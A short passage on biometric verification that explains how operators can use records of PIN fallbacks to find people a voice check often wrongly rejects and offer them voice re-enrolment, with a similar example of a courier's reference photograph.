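Operators can use records of fallback use to find people whom the check often wrongly rejects, without labelling anyone by sex, age or race. If someone fails the voice check nine times in a month and enters the right PIN each time, the most likely explanation is a poor voice template rather than intruders who know the PIN. The assistant can then offer to re-enrol the person's voice in the room where they usually speak. A delivery company could similarly offer to replace a courier's reference photograph before treating a series of mismatches as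 fraud.
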